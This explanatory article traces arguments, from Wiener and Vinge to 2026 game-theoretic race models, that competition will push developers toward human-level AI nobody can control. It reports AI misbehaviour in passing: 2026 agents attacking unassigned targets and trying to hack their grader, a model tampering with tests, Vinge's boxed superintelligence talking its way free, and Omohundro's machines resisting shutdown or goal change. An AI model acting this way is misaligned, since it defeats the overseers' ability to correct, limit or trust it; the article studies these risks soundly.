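# Warnings that economic, social and political forces will produce human-level AI that no one can control

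## What the warnings claim

Human-level AI, which many sources call artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Since 1960, scientists and writers have warned that competition for profit, power and prestige will lead people to build it before anyone can control it. According to these warnings, even developers who see the danger and would rather wait will go ahead because of what they expect from rivals, investors and governments. Some developers now agree, and on 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies with the most capable models, asked within hours of each other for limits on their own industry, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

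Loss of control, in this debate, means that people can no longer correct, limit or shut down AI systems that affect them. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers, or people generally, want it to pursue. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) call a system aligned with its users or designers if it acts as they intend. Operators may keep control of a badly aligned system if they can switch it off. They may also lose control of a well-aligned system, which then stays harmless only while its aims stay good. OpenAI's co-founders raised this worry about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. VandeHei and Allen quote them as writing that, even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

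### Four premises

The warning combines four premises:

1. People can build human-level AI.
2. Present methods do not ensure that people can control it.
3. Outside pressures lead developers to proceed anyway.
4. No single developer or state can stop the process alone.

Any of them could be false while the others are true, and a different part of the warning would then fail.

The warnings assume that human-level AI can be built. If it can't, there is no such system to lose control of, though companies might still waste fortunes pursuing it and weaker systems might still do damage. This assumption was once the easiest part of the argument to reject, but rejecting it has become harder. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI was surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain". His company sells AI, but he was arguing for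 slowing its development. Timing matters too, since few people would race to build something they thought was far off. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list the belief that AGI is feasible *soon* among the assumptions behind racing.

Doubts about control start from the way developers make AI systems. They train a modern model rather than writing it line by line: a program adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output scores well on examples. Different behaviours can earn the same score. A model rewarded for passing software tests may learn to write good code or to tamper with the tests, and its developers may not find out which until it meets a situation where the two differ. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a small case from the training of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward, and the model kept writing fluent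 English but became as offensive as it could. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. Grey and Segerie reasonably class this as an accident, but it shows that training on a score can produce behaviour nobody intended. In a more serious case in 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had assigned to them and tried to hack the program that graded their work, as Amodei describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

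The warning needs only the claim that control is unproven when developers press on. *Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever* (Barten and Yampolskiy, 2023) goes further. It claims that once an AI has a goal and improves itself, no known method can adjust that goal, and that the AI can be expected to resist the attempt because a new goal would get in the way of the old one. Amodei thinks the outcome depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If control were already assured, a race would end in machines that obey, and the remaining question would be whom they obey. That could still be a disaster, though a different one from losing control. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the few people in command of a controlled superintelligence would hold a decisive advantage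 over the rest of their own country.

Without outside pressures, developers who knew that no one had solved the problem of controlling human-level AI would presumably wait to build it. A catastrophe could still happen through ignorance or bad luck, but economic and political forces would no longer explain it. The argument that such pressures exist is familiar from other industries. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety. Grey and Segerie describe how one company cuts its testing to move ahead and its rivals then cut theirs to catch up, which leaves all of them in roughly the same relative positions as before, but with less safety than any of them wanted.

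But drug companies compete just as hard and rarely behave this way. Grey and Segerie attribute the difference to regulators who demand tests before sale, courts that award heavy damages, and patients and insurers who prefer proven medicines. When Grey and Segerie wrote, AI developers faced little of this. So the premise about pressure holds for competition under weak rules but is doubtful for competition in general.

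Finally, the warnings claim that no single company or government could stop the process. If one could, the remedy would be to persuade whoever makes its decisions. Under Amodei's plan of September 2026, Anthropic could admit outside evaluators on its own, but common limits on the speed of progress needed the other companies and some legal help from government. A worldwide arrangement needed agreement among states that distrust one another. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports one expert's view that such an arrangement could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

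Developers and states might be able to stop the process by acting together, though none of them can stop it alone. Restraint by one party can sometimes help too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race, because the rival then has less to fear.

### Where the pressure comes from

The forces are commercial, political and social, and all three may influence a single decision. They do not all push towards recklessness. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman credit commercial competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

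The clearest commercial pressure comes from investors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that while Amodei was calling for slower progress, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. A company that has raised money on that promise will find it hard to explain a long delay. As an example of the pressure for revenue, Grey and Segerie cite Meta, which they say kept designing addictive features for Instagram after its own research had found harm to teenagers. For the fight over market position, they cite trading firms that adopted fast algorithms to gain an edge before exchanges had adequate circuit breakers, which contributed to sudden crashes.

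Political rivalry between states is quite open. The United States government put "Winning the Race" into the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan. Companies often invoke this rivalry when they lobby. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI argued against rules on the use of copyrighted material by saying that they would hurt America's chances against China. Companies also lobby for rules, and some suspect them of doing so for their own benefit. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules shaped by an industry to serve itself. He said large companies could absorb the costs and small ones could not. Regulation has also weakened. A 2023 order by President Biden required companies that built powerful models to share safety details with the government, but President Trump rescinded it.

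The social forces are harder to document. Prestige and career incentives work partly through hiring. Grey and Segerie count access to the best talent among the rewards for being first, so a laboratory with a reputation for breakthroughs can recruit the people who will make the next one. In the most concrete example, however, hiring encouraged responsible practices. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then "almost without fail" take an interest in the practice. This is his account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is believable, and it would reward speed just as readily if engineers admired speed. User demand gives little protection, because customers can see what a product does far more easily than they can judge its safety. Hundreds of thousands of people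 already pay for chatbots that companies market as friends and lovers.

Another pressure is the belief that nobody can stop the technology. Das (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?*, quotes a typical statement of it: "You cannot stop these models from getting better", because of business pressure and because China may go ahead if America stops. Karpf answers that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", since regulation changes what is profitable. Even if the belief is false, it affects what developers do. A developer who is certain that someone else will build the system sees no benefit in holding back, and each developer who reasons this way gives the others more reason to think the same. In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum denied that countries were yet in a race to AGI, but warned that talk of a race could start one.

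### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can show how firms that prefer safety might still abandon it. In a simple example, two firms each decide whether to be careful or to rush, without knowing what the other has decided. Firm A's payoff is listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B is careful | B rushes |
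|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by rushing. Rushing gives A one more point either way, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, so both rush and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. This can happen whenever both firms believe these are the payoffs, even if neither is greedy or foolish.

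Now suppose that both firms take the danger more seriously. A firm that rushes while the other is cautious still beats its rival, but it may also lose control of what it has built, so winning this way is worth less to it than if both had been cautious.

| Assurance game | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A rushes | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by matching B's choice. If B is careful, A gets 4 by being careful and 3 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by rushing. There are now two stable outcomes, both careful or both rushing, and which one they reach depends on trust. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. A's average payoff is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* from being careful and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from rushing, so A does better on average by being careful when *p* is greater than one half.

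This is why a verified agreement can hold by itself in the assurance game. Inspection gives each firm good reason to put *p*, the chance that the other is careful, above one half, without changing the payoffs. Above that point, neither firm wants to cheat. The inspection need not be perfect. Katzke and Futerman, who call this game a trust dilemma, observe that less trust is needed as the payoff gap between shared caution and a shared race widens. If the value of shared caution in the table rose from 4 to 10, for instance, *p* would need to be only slightly above one in eight.

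The same inspectors would achieve much less in the prisoner's dilemma, because each firm would gain a point by rushing even if it were certain that the other was careful. An agreement there needs a penalty for rushing. With the payoffs in the table, a certain penalty of more than one point makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed two points. Repeating the game can sometimes replace the penalty, since a firm that cheats today may face a rushing rival in every later round. That threat is weak if the first firm to succeed expects to win permanently.

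Katzke and Futerman argue that rivalry between states over superintelligence is an assurance game. They reason that anyone who thinks the technology is powerful enough to decide a contest between superpowers must also think that losing control of it would be ruinous, and that it is likely to provoke an attack from the side that is falling behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma and lower the payoffs in steps, first for a race that both sides join and then for a lone racer, until racing against a careful rival brings no gain. A country still does better to race if its rival does, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn to agreements and deterrence as ways to keep the rival from racing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) raises the practical question of how much the first side to break an agreement improves its chance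 of winning, and how much safety both sides then lose.

The answer depends on the firms' beliefs, which may differ. Suppose that A thinks the danger is slight and has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, while B has those of the assurance game. A will rush, and B, knowing this, does better to rush too. One confident firm is enough to make a cautious one rush, which is a good reason to doubt that warning those who are already worried can prevent a race. Formal models of AI races add more rivals and differences in skill.

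### Harm to people outside the game

Both tables record only what the two firms gain and lose. They leave out externalities, which are harms or benefits to people who had no part in the decision. If each firm that rushes also imposed a loss of 5 on the public, the public would lose 10 when both rush, but the firms' payoffs would still be 2 each and their reasoning would not change. Some of the harm from a disaster would fall on the firms' own staff and owners. That part does belong in the firms' payoffs, and it can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The payoffs still leave out the harm to everyone else, so even an agreement that both firms keep may set a level of care that suits them but is too low for the public.

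States can gamble with outsiders' lives in the same way. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, with human survival at stake. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or gain a decisive military advantage. The government counts those two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds because 10 per cent is the lower risk. A citizen of a third country, who has no say in the decision, might live through Chinese dominance, so she would want to know how much of the 20 per cent was dominance and how much was extinction.

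Governments can make companies take some of this harm into account by making them pay for it, but the amount has to be high enough. In Grey and Segerie's account, Ford knew that the Pinto's fuel tank could explode in a collision, calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a recall, and went on making the car. Liability is weaker still when the possible damage exceeds everything a company owns, because the company can't lose more than that. Testing before sale, as with drugs, does not depend on anyone's ability to pay afterwards.

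## 1960 to 2005: The first warnings and the first replies

The first scientists to warn that people might lose control of intelligent machines hardly mentioned competition. The argument that rivals would push each other into building such machines came a generation later. A version of that argument reached a wide public in 2000, and replies appeared within weeks.

### Wiener and Good on the machine itself

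Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the belief that a machine can do only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. Wiener was an MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His counterexample was a checkers program that chose moves by weighting features of the position, such as the value of the pieces and their freedom to move. From time to time it paused to review its earlier games and find the weights that went best with winning. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it.

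Wiener also warned that a fast machine may finish its task long before anyone understands its methods. People may therefore have the power to stop it and not know that they should. He compared them to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because they can't sense their body's position. In one of his examples, a factory owner programs his plant for maximum output and goes bankrupt because of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another, a machine that has learned from war games wins on points at the cost of the country's survival. He concluded that if people can't interfere in time, they must be "quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they want.

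Outside pressures come up only in passing. Wiener thought learning machines would probably one day control nuclear launches, but he did not ask what would drive a government to allow it. He rejected the "naive assumption" that using new powers faster is always better, without naming any rival who might make people hurry. But in a Cold War newspaper report reposted by the blog Afflictor, he guessed that automatic factories would take 10 or 20 years to become established, and said a war with Russia would bring them sooner.

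Five years after Wiener's article, the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, considered an "ultraintelligent machine", or superintelligence in today's terms. Designing machines is intellectual work, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quotes this condition in full in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

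The argument has a gap, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and the explosion would then die out. Good also wrongly thought that such a machine would probably exist before 2000. His reasoning does not involve rivalry. If anything, he gave people a reason to hurry, since his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on the *early* construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He later stressed the dangers as well as the promise in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), and proposed an association to deal with the dangers.

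Wiener and Good both gave reasons to think control would be difficult, but neither explained why people who understood the difficulty would go ahead anyway.

### Vinge's argument from competition

Vinge offered an explanation in March 1993, at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He first considered whether greater-than-human intelligence could be built. Computer hardware had improved steadily for decades, and he said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed that it might never arrive, because the hardware of the time could be ten billion times too weak if single neurons did far more computing than most experts believed.

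Vinge then argued that if it can happen, it will. Even if every government in the world understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", he wrote, progress would continue, because each advance in automation brings a large economic, military or even artistic advantage. A law or custom that forbids such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

Vinge doubted that people who failed to prevent superintelligence could keep it locked up. He asked his readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of the masters' time. He had little doubt that within a few years of its own time the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that would also set it free.

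The remaining hope was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than machines without them, so human competition would favour the dangerous kind. On this argument, competition affects which machines people build as well as when they build them. A developer who knew how to build a safe machine could still lose the market to someone who left the safeguards out.

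Vinge's argument about governments is weaker than it sounds. If all of them fear the outcome, it isn't clear who the "someone else" is. He must mean that some government would break the ban or that a private group would evade it. But deadly fear can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each government prefers to hold back as long as the others do. Vinge's conclusion then holds only if the advantage outweighs even deadly fear or if governments could not check on each other. He argued for neither, and the only ban he cited comes from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. His remark about *every* advance in automation is harder to answer. If each advance brings its own benefits, a ban has to outlaw something useful before anything dangerous has appeared.

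The step about rules in Vinge's argument is also too broad. A rule makes a machine less useful to its buyer only if it stops the machine from doing what he wants. Wiener's factory owner would have paid for a rule that halted production when the bottles stopped selling. Sellers can profit from safeguards that protect a machine's owner, so Vinge's argument works only for safeguards that protect everybody else.

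Vinge thought people could still influence the outcome by setting the initial conditions. He hoped that what he called intelligence amplification, using networks and better interfaces to make people smarter, would be safer than building separate minds. But he ended up unsure, because evolution had taught humans to see competition as deadly, and a machine built from scratch might turn out kinder than an amplified person.

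### Joy's case for giving up some research

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000) brought the subject to readers of *Wired*, a magazine that had long celebrated digital technology. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer manufacturer Sun Microsystems, which made him hard to dismiss as an enemy of machines. He worried that the products of genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules) might copy themselves and spread. He expected computers powerful enough for human-level intelligence by about 2030, and thought it would be a small step from one intelligent robot to a species of them.

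Joy explained the pressure by comparing these technologies with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century, which had come largely from government laboratories. For a time at least, a nuclear bomb required rare materials and secret information, and other countries could detect a test by its radioactivity. The new technologies came almost entirely from companies, which expected to sell them and faced pressure from competitors. No one profited by publicising the dangers. Joy feared that once the knowledge had spread, small groups could cause mass destruction without large facilities. This fear concerns misuse more than loss of control, and it applies more to engineered germs than to human-level AI.

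Government ownership had not guaranteed restraint either, as Joy's account of the atomic bomb shows. Robert Oppenheimer led the American project because he was concerned that Hitler might get the bomb. After Germany surrendered, some physicists felt that the work should perhaps stop, but Oppenheimer argued for continuing, saying that the new United Nations ought to know about atomic weapons. Joy thought the work more likely continued because of momentum, since the first test was close. He also quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson, who had felt the "glitter" of nuclear weapons himself and blamed the sense of power they gave scientists. This is better evidence than anything in Vinge, because a dangerous project continued after the rivalry that started it had ended. But it is a single case, and the United States was still at war with Japan.

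Joy proposed relinquishment, by which he meant that people should stop developing technologies that are too dangerous and accept limits on the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His model was the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons. The reasoning behind that decision was that such weapons take enormous effort to create but little to copy, so a country that invents them arms its enemies. A treaty banning biological weapons followed in 1972, and one banning chemical weapons in 1993.

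The United States' decision to give up germ weapons shows that a state can sometimes do better by stopping alone, contrary to Vinge's claim that abstaining only helps others. No company lost a profitable product, however, so the precedent does not show that an industry can do the same. Joy knew that commerce made his proposal harder to carry out. Inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden from permitted research inside private firms, on a scale nobody had attempted, while the firms defended their trade secrets. He suggested new protection for intellectual property, an ethical code like the Hippocratic oath, and scientists brave enough to blow the whistle. He did not specify which AI research he wanted to stop.

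Some critics thought the warnings premature. Nathan Myhrvold, then on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, said in a press report reposted by IATP that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology because change frightens them. That is a reason to start out sceptical, but it doesn't prove that a particular prediction is false. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, made two sharper points, excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*. He wrote that faster chips do not automatically become smarter, which challenges the premise that human-level AI is on its way. He also argued that if people still cannot agree whether cars were good for society, they can hardly judge in advance which inventions to forgo.

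### Brown and Duguid: society as a brake

The most substantial reply to Joy's picture of unstoppable progress came from John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused him of tunnel vision for seeing the technology coming but overlooking the governments, courts, markets, protesters and professional bodies that would shape it. In a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they called this error technological determinism, the belief that technology determines social outcomes, so that anyone who understands the technology can predict the future. They thought optimists and pessimists make this error equally, and argued that technology and society change each other as they evolve.

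Brown and Duguid's main example was nuclear power. In 1940 a physicist at Caltech predicted household uranium supplies and family nuclear rockets. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it ended up with about 100. Brown and Duguid credited environmentalists, anti-nuclear protests, regulators, treaties, and the alarm that followed the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Genetically modified crops had seemed just as unstoppable in the late 1990s. Then consumers boycotted them, Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds, and traces of StarLink, a modified corn, were found where they shouldn't have been. Brown and Duguid wrote that StarLink had earned its owner less than $1 million in licence fees and was costing it hundreds of millions.

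This objection is to the premise that outside pressures lead developers to proceed regardless. It refutes any claim that they always do, because some pressures push the other way, and a forecast that leaves those out will be wrong. It is a stronger objection to Vinge, who wrote that whatever can happen will, than to Joy, who had asked for treaties, inspections and a professional code. Brown and Duguid described Joy's solution as individual scientists refusing to do dangerous work, which was only part of what he proposed.

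But their examples are less reassuring about human-level AI. Society slowed nuclear power partly because accidents had frightened people, and it had time to react because each accident was limited. If the first AI accident were one that nobody could recover from, there would be no time to react. The StarLink affair hurt the company responsible, which gave the company a strong reason to change course. The history of nuclear technology is also more mixed than they suggested. Household reactors never arrived, but the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. Much the same institutions that held back civilian nuclear technology failed to prevent an arms race in which each side feared the other.

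Brown and Duguid also argued that warnings can defeat themselves. They wrote that Thomas Malthus, by warning that population would outgrow the food supply, helped to prevent that outcome. A year later they gave a different account, in which farming became more productive and city life reduced the size of families. In that account, society escaped for reasons that had little to do with the warning, and the people who did act on it used it to justify harsh laws against the poor. The case therefore shows that an extrapolation can fail, but it is a poor example of a useful alarm. It also supports another of their points, that exaggerated threats can lead to repression.

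A separate part of the reply denied that human-level AI was near. Brown and Duguid wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the learning abilities, language, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old. They later cited a poll at a robotics conference in 2000, in which experts rated the possibility that robots would *eventually* displace human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five. The comparison with a child was reasonable in 2000 but is much less accurate now, especially on language. The argument about institutions does not depend on this comparison, and defenders of that argument made it again in 2025 and 2026 about far more capable systems.

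### Kurzweil: relinquishment as economic suicide

The inventor Ray Kurzweil had prompted Joy's worries when the two met in a hotel bar in 1998. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed that the dangers were real but disagreed with Joy's remedy. He said that he often found himself defending Joy against people who thought the technologies were impossible.

He argued that giving up whole fields would abandon people with cancer and other diseases whom the same research might help, and would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". He also saw no single project to cancel, since nanotechnology was the outcome of a general trend towards smaller components, which countless teams were following for different purposes. A ban, he said, would drive the work underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would pursue it.

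Kurzweil's second reason for carrying on was the same pressure that the warning describes. This argument is persuasive against one company or country stopping alone. If all of them stopped together, none would fall behind the others, though all would lose the benefits. His prediction that the work would go underground depends on how easy it is to hide. A few people can grow a germ in a small laboratory, but a project that needs a large staff and conspicuous equipment would be harder to hide.

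Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead of broad bans, which meant giving up only particular designs within a field. Nanotechnologists, for example, would agree not to build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment. Another safeguard would make each device fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. Regulators, police surveillance and technical defences would deal with the remaining dangers. These are sensible rules for nanotechnology. Kurzweil also asked who could say that robots more intelligent than people would stay friendly, but he offered no comparable rule for them.

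Kurzweil pointed to computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up. Many people had expected viruses to destroy the networks they spread through, but he estimated that the damage was less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefits of computing. He expected society to respond far more intensely to anything that could kill. His argument challenges the premise that people lack the means of control, and it works for threats that leave time to learn from early failures. People wrote both the viruses and the defences, at about the same speed, and most victims could repair their machines. Wiener was concerned about machines too fast for anyone to correct, and a more intense response after the event would not help with those.

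### The evidence missing in 2005

In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) argued that people must accept the competitive motives that evolution gave them, but can choose the motives of the machines they design. He called for a broad political movement to regulate the machines' motives. That movement would still have to answer Vinge's objection that competitors gain by leaving such rules out of their machines.

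No one in this exchange had modelled the competition. Vinge asserted that the advantage of each advance would overcome fear, and Kurzweil that abstaining would be suicidal, but neither estimated how large the advantage was, how much care a developer would sacrifice for it, or whether more rivals would make things worse. No developer was close to human-level AI, either. Joy, who had designed software and microprocessors for some 25 years, wrote that he had never had the feeling of designing an intelligent machine. Since no one could yet watch a company choose between caution and a lead over its rivals, both sides had to argue from the examples of bombs, reactors, crops and computer viruses.

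## 2006 to 2026: Models of why rivals take less care

Vinge had claimed that competition would favour machines without safety rules, but he gave no reason why such a machine would resist correction once it was running. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave one in a 2008 article on what he called basic AI drives. He later connected those drives with competition in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (Omohundro 2013), which a journal published in 2014. He argued that military and economic pressures lead designers to build machines that act on their own and pursue their goals rationally, and that rational machines will protect themselves.

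### Why competition might favour machines that resist limits

The argument starts with speed, because a system that waits for a person to approve each new action can go no faster than the person. In missile defence, or in high-frequency trading, where milliseconds matter, the side that removes the person gains an advantage. Omohundro cited a prediction in a 2010 US Air Force report that people would be the weakest part of a wide range of systems by 2030. Removing people also saves money, because a company can copy a program that needs no staff almost for free.

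The second step in Omohundro's argument is that when lives or profits are at stake, designers will want their systems to decide as rationally as their computers allow. Israel's Iron Dome, a missile defence system, needed two interceptors, at $50,000 each, to shoot down one rocket, which might have cost a few hundred dollars and might be heading for an empty field. Its control system therefore had to weigh the harm expected from a rocket against the expected cost of intercepting it, and decide which rockets to ignore. Economists represent such choices with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. A rational system picks the action with the highest average number, while a system whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes make inconsistent choices.

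His third step is the most disputed. Omohundro imagined a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible. If someone unplugs it, it wins no more games, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire money and computers, which would improve its play, and to stop anyone from changing its goal to include checkers. These aims arise without being programmed because they help to achieve the goal, and most other goals would produce them too.

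Omohundro concluded that safe systems need more resources than harmful ones to compete with them, because safety limits use up resources. He proposed starting with limited systems that designers could mathematically prove safe, then using each one to help build a more powerful successor. This would take patience, which the pressures he described discourage.

The step from rational choice to self-protection is weaker than the chess example suggests. Iron Dome can weigh costs well and still have no reason to prevent someone from switching it off next week, if its utility function covers only the present attack and all it can do is fire. The danger comes from machines that plan far ahead and can take a wide range of actions. Commercial pressure may well favour those machines, since an assistant that can run a project for a month is worth more than one that answers questions. But that is a claim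 about what customers want, and it does not follow from rationality. Modern developers also train their models without writing down a utility function. The OpenAI agents that tried to hack their grading program in 2026 did pursue a goal by means they had not been assigned, as Omohundro would have expected, but this is not evidence that they were trying to survive.

### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a mathematical model of the pressure Omohundro had described in words. A journal version followed in 2016. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, set by chance between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest value of *c* −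 *s* finishes first, so precautions always slow a team down. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome, because its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

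Suppose that two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, that both know this, and that enmity is 1. The weaker team gets nothing by losing, so it is willing to drop all its precautions, for a score of 0.5. The stronger team can set its safety no higher than 0.3, because 0.8 − 0.3 is also 0.5 and any more care would put its rival ahead. The stronger team wins, and the chance of disaster is 0.7. If its lead were 0.9, it could set its safety at 0.9, and the chance of disaster would fall to 0.1. The weaker team loses in both cases, but the gap between the teams determines how dangerous the winning AI is.

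The leader can take more care when enmity is lower. If *e* falls to 0.5 in the first example, the leader can raise its safety to 0.6. The follower could then win only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, so it would expect less than 0.3 from winning. It would expect 0.3 from losing, because it gets 0.5 if the leader succeeds, which happens with probability 0.6. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

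This rule assumes that every team knows every team's capability. Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability and teams that know no team's capability, including their own. When teams know no capabilities, all *n* of them choose the same safety. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by *µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also takes an added risk in the one case out of *n* in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), and teams choose complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. When each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1, so weaker teams take more risk.

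The chance of disaster follows from these formulas. Here are some cases, rounded to the nearest per cent:

| Maximum capability (*µ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Teams (*n*) | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

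Less enmity always lowers the risk of disaster. So does a higher *µ*, which means that skill matters more and skimping on precautions gains less. More teams usually raise the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then skimp on precautions, and the most capable team is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With *µ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, for example, moving from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

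Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised to find that information can be dangerous. The risk is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. They thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to that condition, because no one knew how hard AI would be to build. That is no longer true of companies, which sell their models and can test each other's. Knowing everyone's capability can be more or less dangerous than knowing only one's own, as the third and fifth rows of the table show. If teams know only their own capability, one that gambles on safety can win only when all the teams are weak. But even a strong leader will gamble if it knows that another team is close behind.

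The model shows that teams that calculate correctly and dislike disaster can still run a large risk of it. The percentages are only illustrations, since no one has measured *µ* or *e* for real companies. The model also assumes much of what people who give these warnings claim: that taking care always slows a team down, that one team wins, that the race ends at that moment, and that nobody can stop or respond to what a rival does.

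### More firms and larger budgets

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a team's capability is random. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead gives each firm a budget to divide between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises the firm's chance of being first, and spending on safety lowers the chance that its AI destroys everyone's prospects. In this model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms spend more on speed and less on safety. A possible reason, based on the 2013 model, is that a firm's own precautions help only if it wins, which is unlikely when it has many rivals.

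In this model, the expected value to a firm of achieving human-level AI turns from positive to negative once the number of firms passes a critical level, but firms race anyway. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could be why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, and ask for rules that would bind their rivals too.

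Larger budgets always bring AI sooner. They also make it safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number, because firms spend some of the extra money on safety, but more dangerous if there are more. A government that restricts computing power in an industry of a few large companies might therefore delay human-level AI but make it less safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest reducing the number of competitors and giving each one more support. They also think a cautious public project could be useful, because private firms would respond by slowing down.

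They also find that if a firm can convincingly commit to a slower pace, its rivals slow down too, and all of them may gain. In the simple prisoner's dilemma, rivals would just exploit such a promise. The difference matters to any company thinking of slowing down first.

Even a single firm would not be perfectly careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience for profits, harm that falls on others, and the contest between rivals. Merging the rivals would end the contest, but the merged firm would still be impatient, and people outside it would still bear much of the harm.

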